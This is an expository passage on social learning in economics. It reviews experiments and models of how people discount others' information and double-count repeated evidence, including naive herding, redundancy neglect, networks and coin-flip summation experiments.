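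Conlon et al. also tested whether people ignored a partner because they wanted to beat him. Telling participants that the partner would not be guessing at all did not shrink the gap. Raising the stakes by half in Chennai, or doubling them online, made no significant difference. Most people seem unaware that they discount a partner's information. In the online experiment, 77 percent said that they had treated both sets of draws the same, but these people responded 15 percent less to the partner's draws than to their own.

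Memory may explain part of the gap. Online participants correctly recalled their own draws 60 percent of the time and the partner's 55 percent of the time. Among those who recalled both, the shortfall was 9 percent (p = 0.06). But people with good memories may differ in other ways, so this doesn't show how much of the gap comes from forgetting.

Two other explanations are harder to dismiss. People may respond less to a summary than to balls they learn about one by one, or making a first guess may commit them to it. When the experimenter in Chennai removed these features in turn, the shortfalls were about as large as in the other rounds, at 38 and 43 percent, but were not statistically significant.

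In one round of the first experiment, people saw their partner's guess and the number of draws behind it instead of the draws themselves. If they also distrusted their partner's reasoning, they should have responded less to the guess than to the draws. They responded about equally, by 0.08 and 0.07. But the response to the draws was already close to zero, so even if people did distrust their partner's reasoning, their response to the guess could hardly have been much lower.

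An ownership discount could also help explain why people in herding experiments go against their own signal only when the odds against it reach about 2:1. Conlon et al. reanalysed an internet experiment by Drehmann, Oechssler and Roider in which participants saw their predecessors' signals as well as their choices. When the total evidence was the same, people were much more likely to choose the urn that their own signal favoured. But their own signal always came last, so they may just have given most weight to the latest signal.

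### Does it matter who does the drawing?

In the last row of the table, online participants did not draw marbles themselves. They watched two animations that differed only in whether the caption called a marble "yours" or "your partner's". The shortfall fell to 4 percent, which is not significantly different from zero (p = 0.27).

When people did not click to draw, their response to their own balls was 0.48, down from 0.53 when they did, and their response to their partner's was 0.46, up from 0.42. The total hardly changed. Clicking seems to have shifted weight from the partner's balls to people's own, which fits Conlon et al.'s favoured explanation that people pay more attention to information they worked to obtain.

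A second analysis of the same guesses gives a less clear answer. The simple measure treats one red ball from a single draw like five red and four white from nine, since red leads by one in both. A fuller model uses all the draws and estimates an exponent for each set, much as Grether's rule does. When nobody had to click, the exponent was 0.46 for people's own draws and 0.36 for their partner's. This 22 percent shortfall is clearly significant, so by this measure the caption alone still affects how much weight people give the draws.

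The discount also seems to depend on the relationship between the partners. Conlon, Mani and colleagues (2021), in *Learning in the Household*, found that husbands responded less than half as much to information their wives had discovered as to their own, even when they knew exactly what it was. Wives did not discount their husbands' information in this way, although both men and women heavily discounted information from strangers. If people discounted information only because they had not drawn it themselves, wives should have discounted their husbands' information too. Perhaps they did, but also deferred to their husbands enough to offset the discount.

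### Can an ownership discount explain the prices in Xiamen?

In the experiment by Çelen and colleagues, the computer drew every ball, including the extra ones for sale. Participants did nothing to produce either kind of evidence, so the closest comparison is the online version without clicking. If a buyer gives each guess 96 percent of the weight of a ball on the log-odds scale, in line with the 4 percent shortfall, the earlier formula for the value of three guesses implies that she should offer about 5 percent less for guesses than for balls at p = 0.75. If she gives each guess only 78 percent of the weight, as the fuller model implies, she should offer nearly 30 percent less. In the sessions without feedback, participants offered 22 percent less. The ownership discount could explain the whole gap in prices or very little of it, depending on which analysis is right.

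A better reason to doubt that an ownership discount explains the gap is that participants named a price before they saw the evidence, so they had to anticipate what it would be worth to them. Someone who underweights a partner's balls without noticing, as most of the online participants apparently did, would expect to use both kinds of evidence equally well and should offer the same price for both. An ownership discount would lower the price only if people also preferred their own information before seeing it. Distrust could lower the price without that preference, because a person who thinks others make mistakes expects their guesses to be worth less before she buys them.

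### Showing the ball behind the guess

*Errors in Learning from Others' Choices* (Foroughifar, 2021) reports an experiment in Toronto that separated the two explanations, again with participants who drew nothing themselves. The 151 participants guessed which of two boxes a ball came from. They saw the ball in one half of the experiment, and in the other half saw only the guess of a "neighbour", an earlier participant who had seen one ball and was paid for being right. The boxes were equally likely at the start, so participants should have followed whichever evidence they had.

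They went against their own ball 4.9 percent of the time and against the neighbour 11.2 percent of the time. The second figure is an average over four groups who knew different things about the neighbour:

| What participants saw | Went against it |
|---|---|
| The neighbour's guess | 14.5% |
| The guess and the neighbour's age, gender and education | 14.1% |
| The guess of a computer that always follows its ball | 9.4% |
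| The neighbour's guess and the ball behind it | Not significantly above 4.9% |

When the neighbour was a computer, participants had no reason to doubt how it would behave, and about half of the extra errors disappeared. The others may have remained because participants still had to infer the ball from the guess, or because they distrusted the computer, as some of them wrote afterwards. Showing participants the ball removed both problems. If people discount any information that is not their own, a gap should have remained, since the ball still belonged to someone else, but the gap became too small to detect. That group had only 39 people, so the experiment could have missed a small effect.

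Errors of this kind also measure only roughly how much weight people give to evidence. A person with only one piece of evidence should follow it even if she gives it half the weight it deserves, or thinks that her neighbour goes against the ball four times in ten. Distrusting the neighbour, or discounting information because it is not her own, can cause errors only by bringing her belief close to 50 percent, where a small random slip can put her on the wrong side.

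Foroughifar also asked participants how likely their guess was to be right, to separate two sources of error: believing that the wrong box was more likely, and choosing a box they themselves considered less likely. Participants chose the box they considered less likely in 1.8 percent of choices, with or without a neighbour. Their beliefs favoured the wrong box 3.1 percent of the time after a ball and 9.5 percent after a neighbour's guess. Foroughifar attributes the increase to wrong expectations about others, because errors in people's own updating occur with or without a neighbour. This is reasonable as long as a guess is no harder to interpret than a ball. If it is harder, the increase also includes mistakes in working out what the neighbour saw.

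Another result suggests that people doubt others' reasoning in particular. Participants who saw their neighbour's background were 5.8 percentage points more likely to follow a neighbour who had taken a course in probability or statistics. A general discount on other people's information can't explain this, because the information is someone else's whether or not the neighbour took such a course. The estimate comes from only 34 participants, though.

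### Wrong about others' accuracy, right about what to do with it

Neither experiment asked people how accurate they thought others were, but Dasaratha and He did. In their study, people judged whether a grid held more orange or purple balls and earned either 5 cents or $1.25 for each correct answer. Other participants first estimated the accuracy of the group on the same pay as themselves. Their estimates averaged 57 percent for the 5-cent group and 60 percent for the $1.25 group, while the actual figures were 63 and 69 percent. They then estimated the other group's accuracy as well, and the averages over all estimates were 56 and 62 percent.

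Participants then saw a guess by one member of each group about the same coin toss, which had determined the majority colour, and stated how likely heads was. Log-odds add up under Bayes' rule, so a regression on these answers shows how much weight participants gave each guess and how accurate a Bayesian would have to think the guess was to give it that weight. The implied accuracies were 56 and 62 percent, almost exactly what participants had stated.

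If both people guessed heads, for example, their true accuracies justify a 79 percent probability of heads. The weights that participants used imply 68 percent, as do participants' stated beliefs about the two people's accuracy. When the better-paid person guessed heads and the other guessed tails, the correct probability is 57 percent and participants' weights imply 56 percent, because underestimating both people's accuracy matters little when their guesses conflict.

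The mistake therefore appears to lie in people's beliefs about how accurate others are. They then use those beliefs almost as Bayes' rule requires, so assumption C on the ladder roughly holds here on average. If participants had also discounted the guesses because they were not their own, they should have given them less weight than their stated beliefs justified, and on average they did not.

The answers about heads alone could not have shown this because, as Dasaratha and He point out, a low weight on a guess may come from a low opinion of its accuracy or from a failure to apply Bayes' rule. The match with the stated beliefs favours the first explanation, but it could still be a coincidence. Augenblick and colleagues found that people overreact to signals as weak as these, and an ownership discount of the right size would cancel that overreaction and produce the same result. Both guesses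 also came from other people, so the task doesn't show how participants would have weighed them against evidence of their own.

Many participants also misjudged how pay affects accuracy, which the averages don't show. Only 55 percent expected the better-paid group to be more accurate, while 19 percent expected no difference and 25 percent expected lower accuracy. When the two guesses disagreed, about four in ten participants sided with the better-paid person, and only 22 percent did so in both versions of the question. Participants who were good at judging the grids themselves were more likely to see that higher pay makes people more accurate. Those who missed this did not spend significantly less time on the task.

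Besides pay, people overlook other clues to others' reliability. In a trial that Nei and Vorjohann (2024) registered as *Selection into social learning*, participants draw two marbles from one of two bags and may then pay for further evidence. A participant with two marbles of the same colour has little reason to pay, whereas one with a marble of each colour has no idea which bag they came from and so has good reason to. In one treatment, the evidence comes only from people who chose to pay, who in theory are guessing blindly. Nei and Vorjohann (2026), in *Selecting into social learning*, report that people fail to allow for this kind of selection. Some uninformed participants mistakenly refused useful information from others, while some well-informed ones mistakenly followed the crowd.

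People also differ in which source they prefer. In the 2021 experiment by Duffy and colleagues, participants in groups of nine chose between a new signal of their own, which was right 70 percent of the time, and the others' earlier guesses, made before the correct answer might have changed. In theory, the majority's earlier guess was right 82 percent of the time when the answer rarely changed and 58 percent of the time when it changed often. About 63 percent of participants chose the better source more than three quarters of the time. Another 19 percent chose their own signal that often, which is consistent with either distrust of others' reasoning or a discount on any information that is not one's own. But 17 percent chose the others' guesses that often, even though their own signal was the better guide when the answer changed often.

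## What happens if everyone thinks others act on private information alone?

People who distrust others learn too little from them, but people can also infer too much if they forget that those they watch have been watching one another. Dan makes this mistake if he hears Ada, Ben and Cleo all guess urn 1 and counts three black balls, although Cleo only followed the first two. *Naïve Herding in Rich-Information Settings* (Eyster and Rabin, 2010) presents a model in which everyone reasons like this, and whole crowds can become certain of something false even in settings where Bayesians always discover the truth.

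Economists usually shorten the model's full name, "best response trailing naive inference", to naive inference. A naive person assumes that each of her predecessors acted only on their own private signal. She applies Bayes' rule to her own ball, believes that others apply it to theirs, and correctly combines what she thinks she has learned. On the ladder of assumptions, she keeps A, B and C and drops only D. She therefore doesn't doubt how well others handle evidence, but she overestimates how much separate evidence they have.

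Eyster and Rabin regard this as a failure of attention and doubt that people actively believe others ignore what they see. If someone asked Dan whether Cleo had listened to Ada and Ben, he would presumably say yes, but he doesn't work out what follows from that when he forms his own opinion. A survey question about other people's habits could therefore miss the error.

### Counting the first signal again and again

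Suppose the four friends state probabilities instead of naming an urn, so that each statement reveals exactly what the speaker believes. We can measure these beliefs in log-odds, scaled so that at p = 0.75 one black ball counts as +1 and one white ball as −1. Ada has drawn three white balls, and Ben, Cleo and Dan have each drawn one black ball.

If all four are Bayesians, each speaker's statement already includes everything said before, so the next speaker adds her own signal to the latest statement and ignores the earlier ones. A naive speaker treats every earlier statement as separate evidence and adds them all up:

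own statement = own signal + sum of all earlier statements

| | Ada | Ben | Cleo | Dan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own signal | −3 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Statement if all are Bayesian | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 |
| Statement if all are naive | −3 | −2 | −4 | −8 |

Ben makes no mistake, because Ada had nobody to listen to. Cleo adds Ada's −3 to Ben's −2, although the −2 already includes the −3, and her own ball's +1 brings her to −4. Dan adds −3, −2 and −4 to his own +1 and gets −8. He therefore puts the odds at 6,561 to 1 in favour of urn 2, even though the six balls drawn so far are evenly split. If the next three speakers also draw one black ball each, they will say −16, −32 and −64.

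Written in terms of the signals alone, Dan's statement is

4 × Ada's signal + 2 × Ben's + 1 × Cleo's + 1 × his own

The first signal has a weight of 2^(t−2) in the t-th speaker's statement, so its weight doubles with each new speaker. The weights of all the signals add up to 2^(t−1). From the second speaker onwards, the first signal therefore always has half of the total weight, while the second signal's share settles at a quarter, the third's at an eighth, and so on. A Bayesian speaking hundredth would give each signal one hundredth of the weight.

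### Why the crowd ends up certain

Bayesian crowds get stuck on a wrong answer only when choices are coarse and signals are limited in strength. Neither condition holds in Eyster and Rabin's model, where people state their exact beliefs and a private signal can be arbitrarily strong. Bayesians there are sure to learn the truth eventually, but a naive crowd still has some chance of settling permanently on the wrong answer, and it becomes certain of whatever answer it settles on.

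After Dan has spoken, the statements add up to −17, so a fifth speaker would need evidence worth more than 17 black balls, or odds of about 129 million to 1, to favour urn 1. Each further speaker roughly doubles the number of balls needed. Strong signals occasionally turn up, but they don't become more common as the line grows, so a crowd that has gone far enough in the wrong direction may never receive one strong enough to correct it.

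Eyster and Rabin simulated an example in which a person who relies on her own signal alone is right 75 percent of the time. The table shows how often people at different places in the line were at least 95 percent sure of an answer.

| Place in line | Bayesian, sure and wrong | Naive, sure and wrong | Bayesian, sure and right | Naive, sure and right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2nd | 0.6% | 0.6% | 30% | 30% |
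| 3rd | 0.7% | 2.2% | 49% | 60% |
| 5th | 0.6% | 7.4% | 72% | 83% |
| 10th | 0.2% | 11% | 94% | 89% |

For a while, naive people, who think others act on private information alone, seem to learn better, because more of them are confident and right. By the tenth person, nearly all of them have made up their minds, and about one in nine lines of people is wrong.

No Bayesian model could produce that last figure, whatever the signals or the rules about who sees whom. If two answers are equally likely at the start, the chance that a Bayesian becomes at least q sure of the wrong one is at most (1 − q)/q. That is about 5 percent for q = 0.95 and 1 percent for q = 0.99. A Bayesian crowd can often be wrong, but it will rarely be very confident in a wrong answer. Eyster and Rabin think this makes the standard theory a poor account of cases where a whole society firmly believes something false.

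Naive beliefs lack the martingale property that Bayesian beliefs have, so one can predict which way they will move on average. If a naive crowd leans towards urn 1, it will on average lean further that way after the next person speaks, because that person counts the same evidence again.

This implies that when naive people agree for a long time without becoming certain, they are probably wrong. Suppose four naive people in a row all say 90 percent, or +2. The first must have had a signal of +2. The second heard +2 and also said +2, so her signal was 0. The third heard statements adding up to +4, so her signal was −2. The fourth heard +6, so her signal was −4. The four signals add up to −4, which is evidence of 81 to 1 for the other urn.

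The error is harder to see when people only name an urn, as in most experiments, because naive people in the standard two-urn line make the same guesses as Bayesians while holding different beliefs. In *Learning to Unlearn*, a theoretical paper from 2025, a Bayesian observer's log-odds stop changing once a cascade begins, while a naive observer's keep moving with every guess. After a thousand identical guesses, a naive observer believes she has seen the equivalent of a thousand balls instead of two, so a single public ball that could unsettle a Bayesian crowd makes no difference to her. Naive inference therefore cannot explain sudden changes of fashion in the way that Bikhchandani and his co-authors proposed.

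### When watching others does harm

On average, seeing what others do never hurts a Bayesian, since she can always ignore it, but it can hurt naive people, who don't know when to ignore it. Suppose each person picks a number between 0 and 1, and the penalty is the square of its distance from the truth, which is either 0 or 1. Someone who knows nothing can pick one half, for a penalty of 0.25. Members of the simulated naive crowd have a penalty of 1 in one case out of nine and 0 otherwise, an average of 0.11, so the crowd still helps them. But if the penalty is the fourth power of the distance, picking one half gives a penalty of only 0.06, while the naive crowd's average is still 0.11, so its members would do better to see nothing at all.

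The harm in this example depends on confident mistakes causing very large losses. If people only had to name the more likely answer, those in the crowd would be right 89 percent of the time, compared with 75 percent on their own.

In another version of the model, watching others is harmful even without any special penalty. Three people take turns forever, and each receives a new private signal at every turn. Any of them would be certain to learn the truth from her own signals alone, but when they watch each other, all three may become convinced of the wrong answer. Each remembers what she said before and so doesn't count her own statements as news. This slows the growth of the early signals' weight from a factor of 2 per turn to about 1.6, which is still fast enough for this to happen.

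Hearing fewer speakers can protect naive people from double counting. In *Rational and Naive Herding*, an earlier version of the work, Eyster and Rabin (2009) considered a line in which each person hears only the one before her. A naive Dan would then add his +1 to Cleo's −1 and arrive at 0, the correct answer. He still wrongly thinks Cleo's opinion reflects only her private information, but he can't count Ada's information twice because he never hears her. The double counting returns when people hear the last two speakers.

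### Subtracting what others have already counted

In a single line, the Bayesian rule is simple: listen to the last speaker. Most real settings are less tidy, and there Bayes' rule demands something that few people would think of. Suppose Ben and Cleo both hear Ada but not each other, and Dan hears all three. With the same signals as before, Ada says −3, and Ben and Cleo each say −2. Dan wants to count every signal once, but Ben's and Cleo's statements both include Ada's. He should therefore add those two and subtract hers:

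Ben (−2) + Cleo (−2) − Ada (−3) + own signal (+1) = 0

A naive Dan would add all three and say −6. Eyster and Rabin (2013), in *Extensive Imitation is Irrational and Harmful*, call the subtraction anti-imitation. If Ben and Cleo say the same as before but Ada sounds more confident of urn 1, Dan should become less confident of it, because Ben's and Cleo's own signals must then have favored urn 1 less.

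If Dan has no ball of his own, he should sometimes lean towards urn 2 even though everyone he listens to favours urn 1. This happens if, for example, Ada says that urn 1 has a chance of five in six, and Ben and Cleo, having heard her, both say two in three. Ben and Cleo each lowered Ada's figure independently, so the combined odds on urn 1 are (2 × 2)/5, or 4:5.

Eyster and Rabin give a still stronger example, in which people speak three at a time. The first three each put the chance at 60 percent, and the next three, after hearing them, do the same. What the second group heard justifies 77 percent, so each of them must have private evidence against it. Someone who hears all six should put the chance at about 23 percent (Eyster and Rabin give 25), but a naive listener would put it at 92.

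For example, a tourist might see a queue of locals outside a café and then learn that the local newspaper gave it top marks. If the locals have also read the review, and the review is better than the queue had led her to expect, she should now think less of the café. The queue was partly an effect of the review, so it is weaker evidence of what the locals know for themselves.

The general result applies when a fully rational observer can extract all the useful information behind the statements she hears. In such settings, some people have to anti-imitate whenever two people share a source, neither hears the other, and a fourth person hears all three. The familiar single line is one of the few arrangements without such a group. But if everyone in a line hears all her predecessors except the latest, a Bayesian imitates about a third of them, ignores a third and anti-imitates a third. According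 to the published version, *Extensive imitation is irrational and harmful*, people should imitate at most one person on net within any connected group. Dan follows this rule when he adds two statements and subtracts one.

### How little neglect is enough?

Few people are likely to double-count as much as the naive people in the model, so it matters whether a milder mistake has the same effect. Eyster and Rabin define redundancy neglect in a way that covers both. A person neglects redundancy if, when her N most recent predecessors all raise their log-odds by x, she raises hers by at least (1 + c)x, for some c above zero. When people act in single file, a Bayesian would raise hers by exactly x, because only the latest statement matters to her, while a naive person would raise hers by Nx.

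They prove that for any c above zero, if everybody neglects redundancy and nobody anti-imitates, a crowd has some chance of becoming certain of the wrong answer, even when private signals can be arbitrarily strong. The proof also requires that people respond to their own signals, but only up to some limit.

People can meet the definition of redundancy neglect and still give too little weight to everyone they hear. Suppose Ada, Ben, Cleo and Dan count each earlier statement at only half its value. With signals of −3, +1, +1 and +1, they say −3, −0.5, −0.75 and about −1.1. Each gives every earlier speaker too little weight, yet Dan still favours urn 2 even though the four signals cancel out, and later speakers with one black ball each will move further from the truth. Herding experiments that find people giving others too little weight therefore don't rule out redundancy neglect. Those experiments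 measure how people weigh their own signal against everybody else's, but whether a crowd goes wrong depends more on how its members weigh early signals against late ones.

Eyster and Rabin illustrate the danger with doctors, who prescribed mercury for syphilis for about four centuries. They admit that it is hard to prove even now that mercury did more harm than good, so the history only motivates the model. In the model, doctors can see what their predecessors prescribed but not whether the patients recovered. A good medicine cures 20 percent of patients and a bad one 10 percent. The first doctor to succeed with a medicine keeps using it until six more patients fail to recover.

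Later doctors copy her, so others learn almost nothing from their prescriptions. A Bayesian who sees 32 doctors using the medicine should still drop it after six failures of her own, just as the first doctor would. A naive doctor thinks that each of the 32 had a separate success. Each supposed success doubles the odds that the medicine is good, and each failure lowers them by only a ninth, so she would need nearly 190 failures to change her mind.

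Bayesian doctors always end up with a good medicine. If each doctor sees few patients, doctors who neglect redundancy, even fairly mildly, tend to keep the first medicine that seemed to work. When only one medicine in ten is good, the first success comes from a bad one 82 percent of the time, so the group can settle on a bad medicine without unusual bad luck.

### Counting paths through a network

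How often a crowd goes wrong also depends on who can see whom. *Network Structure and Naive Sequential Learning* (Dasaratha and He, 2017) extends naive inference to networks in which each person sees only some of her predecessors. A naive person adds her own signal to the statements she can see. The weight of Ada's signal in Dan's statement then equals the number of paths from him back to her.

The full line has four such paths: direct, through Ben, through Cleo, and through Cleo and then Ben. These give the weight of 4 found earlier. If Ben and Cleo can't hear each other, the last path disappears and the weight falls to 3. For a whole network, the path counts are the entries of the matrix (I − M)⁻¹, where M records who sees whom and I is the identity matrix.

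Dasaratha and He define a person's influence on Dan as her share of all the paths that start from him, including the path of length zero that stands for his own signal. Ada's influence in the full line is 4 out of 8. They show that a naive society learns the truth if and only if every individual's influence shrinks to zero as the line grows, provided that signals have finite variance and nearly everyone can trace a path back to some early speaker. Almost all common models of social networks do not meet this condition, because so many later people pass on the early speakers' opinions.

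To compare networks, they give every link the same strength q between 0 and 1, so that people count each earlier statement at q times its value. This approximates a network in which each person sees each predecessor with probability q. If signals follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ around +1 in one state and −1 in the other, then

chance that the crowd ends up certain and wrong = Φ(−(1/σ) × √((q + 2)/q))

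where Φ gives the area under the standard bell curve to the left of a point. The table applies the formula to signals that are right 84 percent of the time (σ = 1) and to weaker ones that are right 75 percent of the time.

| Link strength (q) | Wrong for good, 84% signals | Wrong for good, 75% signals |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.2% | 12% |
| 0.5 | 1.3% | 7% |
| 0.25 | 0.1% | 2% |
| 0.1 | 0.0002% | 0.1% |

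People in denser networks more often end up with wrong beliefs. When the network is sparse, the first few dozen people hear little from one another, so their statements contain a lot of separate evidence that later people can use. In a dense network, everybody hears the first speakers and people settle on a view before much evidence has arrived. Density would make no difference to Bayesians in the long run, which is why Dasaratha and He chose to study it in an experiment comparing the two theories.

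Under the theorem about mild neglect, the crowd has some chance of going wrong forever, but the same table shows that this chance can be very small. People who count each predecessor at a tenth of full value still neglect redundancy once they have heard from enough of them, yet with these signals the crowd goes wrong forever at most one time in a thousand. The doctors fare so much worse because their first piece of good news is usually false.

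In a society of two groups that mostly listen to their own members, stronger links between the groups, like greater density, make it more likely that everyone ends up wrong. If the links are weaker and people's choices are too coarse to reveal their exact beliefs, the groups can disagree for ever, even though each observes an unlimited number of the other's members.

### Truths that a crowd cannot keep

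In all these examples, a naive crowd goes wrong because its first members had misleading signals (or, with the doctors, a lucky patient). Gagnon-Bartsch and Rabin (2015), in *Naive Social Learning, Mislearning, and Unlearning*, ruled out this cause by having a very large number of people act at the same time. Each generation sees only the previous generation's choices. The first generation acts on private signals alone, and because it is so large, its choices reveal the truth to the second, but a naive third generation can still go wrong.

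Their example is about farmers who may switch to a new seed. The seed grows well in one type of soil, salty or ordinary, and badly in the other, but at first nobody knows which is which. Seventy percent of farmers have salty soil. Half of all farmers have a private signal that is right 80 percent of the time, and the other half know nothing and stay with the old seed. Each village sees how many farmers in the previous village adopted the new seed.

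Suppose the seed in fact suits ordinary soil. In the first village, the farmers who adopt it are those with a signal that it suits their own soil:

0.5 × (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 19 percent

If the seed had suited salty soil, the figure would have been 31 percent. Farmers in the second village see 19 percent and correctly conclude that the seed is for ordinary soil, so all the farmers with that soil adopt it and nobody else does, which makes adoption there 30 percent.

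The third village expects to see 19 percent or 31 percent adoption, because it thinks that farmers in the second village used only their own signals. It sees 30 percent, which is much closer to 31, so it decides that the seed is for salty soil. The 70 percent of farmers with salty soil then plant a seed that fails, and the other 30 percent give up one that works, so every farmer makes the wrong choice. The fourth village sees 70 percent adoption, which is also closer to 31 than to 19, so it makes the same mistake, as does every village after it.

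Gagnon-Bartsch and Rabin use "unlearning" for the loss of a known truth and "abandoned state" for a truth that a naive society can never settle on. Unlearning happens here because farmers who have learned from others adopt in larger numbers, and the next village mistakes their confidence for favorable evidence about the seed. If more than about 61 percent of farmers had signals of their own, adoption in the second village would look more like what the third village expects from ordinary soil, and the truth would not be lost.

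With only two possible states and the same tastes for everyone, large naive generations always keep believing the truth. Abandoned states appear when tastes differ, as with the farmers, or when there are more possible truths than choices. For example, if one investment is slightly better than another, everyone who has learned this picks it, and naive observers of this unanimous choice come to believe that the favourite is as good as it could be and the alternative as bad as it could be. Large generations simplify the argument, but a naive crowd that acts one person at a time can't settle on an abandoned state either.

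The farmers stay wrong permanently only if they overlook something obvious. By their own reasoning, adoption should never be much above 31 percent, but they see 70. In the model, they put this down to chance, although in a large village chance would be extremely unlikely to produce it. Real farmers might wonder whether their neighbours had been copying. Eyster and Rabin called this feature of naive inference problematic, because people who see such surprising patterns may discover their mistake. The step at which the farmers lose the truth is more believable than the later ones, since hardly anyone who expected 31 percent would be surprised by 30.

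### Other ideas of what people think about others

Naive inference is one of several theories that keep most of standard game theory but change what people believe about one another. Another is cursed equilibrium, which Eyster and Rabin introduced in 2005. In a cursed equilibrium, people know how often others take each action but overlook how those actions depend on what others privately know. The usual example is an auction for something of uncertain value, such as an oil field. A cursed bidder who wins fails to realise that the others bid less because their information was less favourable.

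A fully cursed Dan would learn nothing from anyone's guess and would follow his own ball. Eyster and Rabin doubt that people go this far when they watch others choose in turn, because seeing Ada pick urn 1 almost forces them to ask why. But they think partial cursedness is the most likely reason people in herding experiments follow others too little. In a crowd that is both partly cursed and naive, people may never become more than, say, 90 percent sure of the truth, and they can become equally sure of a falsehood.

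Level-k reasoning also leads to naive inference. In its simplest form, people at level 1 think everybody else chooses at random, so they follow their own signal. People at level 2 think everybody else is at level 1. Like naive people, they therefore assume that others follow only their own signals, and in a simple line the two groups behave identically. The theories explain Dan's mistake differently. At level 2 he holds a definite false belief about Cleo, whereas in Eyster and Rabin's account he has failed to think about her properly. *Limited belief propagation and contingent thinking* (2026) develops the second view and derives redundancy neglect from a general difficulty with reasoning about events that have two causes, as in the Monty Hall puzzle. Cleo's statement has two causes, her own ball and what she heard from others.

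Level-k reasoning also shows why Dan can be wrong even if he reasons well himself. If he knows that Cleo is naive, he can work out from −3, −2 and −4 that the signals were −3, +1 and +1, and adding his own +1 gives the correct answer, 0. If he wrongly thinks she is Bayesian, he adds his +1 to her −4 and says −3. A perfect Bayesian who is mistaken about how others update therefore also gets the wrong answer, though a naive Dan would be further off.

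In a fourth theory, people know correct statistics about others' actions, but too few of them. Guarino and Jehiel (2013), in *Social Learning with Coarse Inference*, assume that people understand only how actions relate to the truth overall, without allowing for what each person had seen when she acted. Their model applies Jehiel's more general analogy-based expectation equilibrium, in which people group situations together and expect the average behaviour across a group in every situation within it. Miettinen (2009), in *The Partially Cursed and the Analogy-based Expectation Equilibrium*, showed that partial cursedness is a special case of this equilibrium.

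| Theory | What Dan supposes about the others | Dan's log-odds for −3, +1, +1, +1 | Long run, if people state exact beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian | They use their signals and what they heard | 0 | Certain and right |
| Naive, or level 2 | They use only their signals | −8 | Certain, sometimes wrong |
| Fully cursed, or level 1 | Their statements are unrelated to their signals | +1 | As good as one's own signal |
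| Coarse inference | They behave as people do on average | Depends on the averages | Right, after overweighting early signals |

Coarse and naive learners both give early signals too much weight, but only coarse learners are sure to find the truth when people state exact beliefs. If choices are limited to a few options, Guarino and Jehiel find that even coarse learners can fall short, however strong signals can be. The two kinds of learners probably differ because coarse learners' averages have to be correct. In *Analogy-Based Expectation Equilibrium and Related Concepts* (Jehiel, 2026), these averages come from feedback about how earlier people behaved in similar situations. If confident crowds were often wrong, people who relied on this feedback would stop treating a confident statement as strong evidence. A naive person would not make this correction, because she never compares her theory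 of what others know with what they do. Coarse inference therefore seems to better describe people who meet the same kind of crowd many times and learn how it turned out, while naive inference seems to better describe people facing a crowd whose record they have never seen.

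## Do people notice that others' choices repeat the same evidence?

The standard urn experiment can't show whether people count repeated evidence more than once, because naive people and Bayesians make the same guesses in it. In *An Experiment on Social Mislearning*, Eyster, Rabin and Weizsäcker (2018) replaced the urns with a sum, which distinguishes the two and requires no statistics. Most participants did well when the last person's guess was the only one they needed to use. Most failed when they had to subtract to avoid counting evidence twice, and on average they would have earned more by ignoring everyone else.

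### Adding up coin flips

The 168 participants were students at University College London, who played in groups of twelve. On her turn, each participant received a private signal equal to the number of heads minus tails in 100 simulated coin flips, so 51 heads and 49 tails would give a signal of +2. She also saw every number earlier participants had entered, and had to enter the sum of all their signals and her own. A perfect entry paid £24, and each unit of error cost 25 pence, so an error of 96 or more paid nothing. Each participant made six entries over three games, one of which counted for payment, and learned the correct sums only at the end.

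In half the sessions, participants moved one at a time for 24 turns. Their entries work like the log-odds that Ada, Ben, Cleo and Dan stated in turn. The textbook rule is therefore to add one's own signal to the latest entry only, while the naive rule is to add it to the sum of all earlier entries. From the third turn on, 14 entries fitted the textbook rule for every one that fitted the naive rule. Participants earned £18.25 on average (76 percent of the maximum), but would have earned £16.99 (71 percent) by entering only their own signals.

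The few who got it wrong also made later entries wrong, though. After the third turn, 75 percent of entries followed the textbook rule but only 17 percent equalled the correct sum, because each new entry included the errors before it. Of the entries that missed, 72 percent erred in the direction that double counting predicts. In one game, several participants added up everything they saw and pushed the entries above 1,800, before others brought them back to near zero. Eyster and colleagues also simulated lines of 48 turns with a similar mix of players. The last player earned £8.26 on average, but would have earned £11.87 by using only his own four signals.

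The single line is also an easy test, because people can pass it without noticing that earlier choices repeat the same evidence. A Bayesian would take the latest number and add their own, but so might someone who just thinks the newest information is the best.

### When the right answer requires subtraction

In the other sessions, four participants moved at once, for six periods. They saw all the entries from earlier periods but not those of the three people moving with them. Let s₁ be the sum of the four signals in period 1 and e₁ the sum of the four entries, and likewise for later periods. If everyone plays correctly:

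- In period 1, participants enter their own signals, so e₁ = s₁.
- In period 2, each adds her own signal to e₁. All four entries now contain s₁, so e₂ = s₂ + 4s₁.
- In period 3, each wants to know s₁ + s₂. Since e₂ contains s₁ four times, she has to take three of them away, so s₁ + s₂ = e₂ − 3e₁.

The correct entry in period 3 is therefore

own signal + e₂ − 3e₁

So each participant has to give negative weight to the entries from period 1 ("anti-imitate" them). A naive participant enters her own signal plus e₂ + e₁, which counts s₁ five times. By the same reasoning, the correct weights on earlier entries, starting from the most recent, are 1, −3 and 9 in period 4, and 1, −3, 9, −27 and 81 in period 6.

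In period 3, where the subtraction is easiest to see, 35 percent of entries followed the correct rule, compared with 10 percent in the last three periods. Across all the periods that required subtraction, 16 percent of entries followed the correct rule and 23 percent fitted the naive rule. Most of the others fitted no simple rule. Eyster and colleagues know of no earlier evidence that people anti-imitate when they should.

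Participants may have failed to use weights like −27 and 81 only because the arithmetic is hard. Period 3 is a better test of whether they noticed the repetition, because the sum is short and doubts about other people didn't justify avoiding it. About 80 percent of the entries in period 2 were exactly right, and therefore contained s₁. Yet on average participants gave e₁ a weight of about 0.1 in period 3, when the correct weight was −3.

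The early signals therefore influenced later entries far too much. The table shows how much an entry rose for each unit of earlier signals. The correct figure is always 1.

| Weight on | Period 2 | Period 3 | Period 4 | Period 5 | Period 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Period-1 signals, actual | 1.0 | 3.0 | 3.1 | 13.5 | 19.6 |
| Period-1 signals, if all are naive | 1 | 5 | 25 | 125 | 625 |
| Period-2 signals, actual | – | 1.0 | 4.0 | 9.1 | 10.1 |

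Some of the later estimates are imprecise (the estimate of 10.1 has a standard error of 10.4), but the pattern is clear. People correctly counted the signals from the period just before theirs. They counted earlier signals several times, though far fewer times than fully naive people would have.

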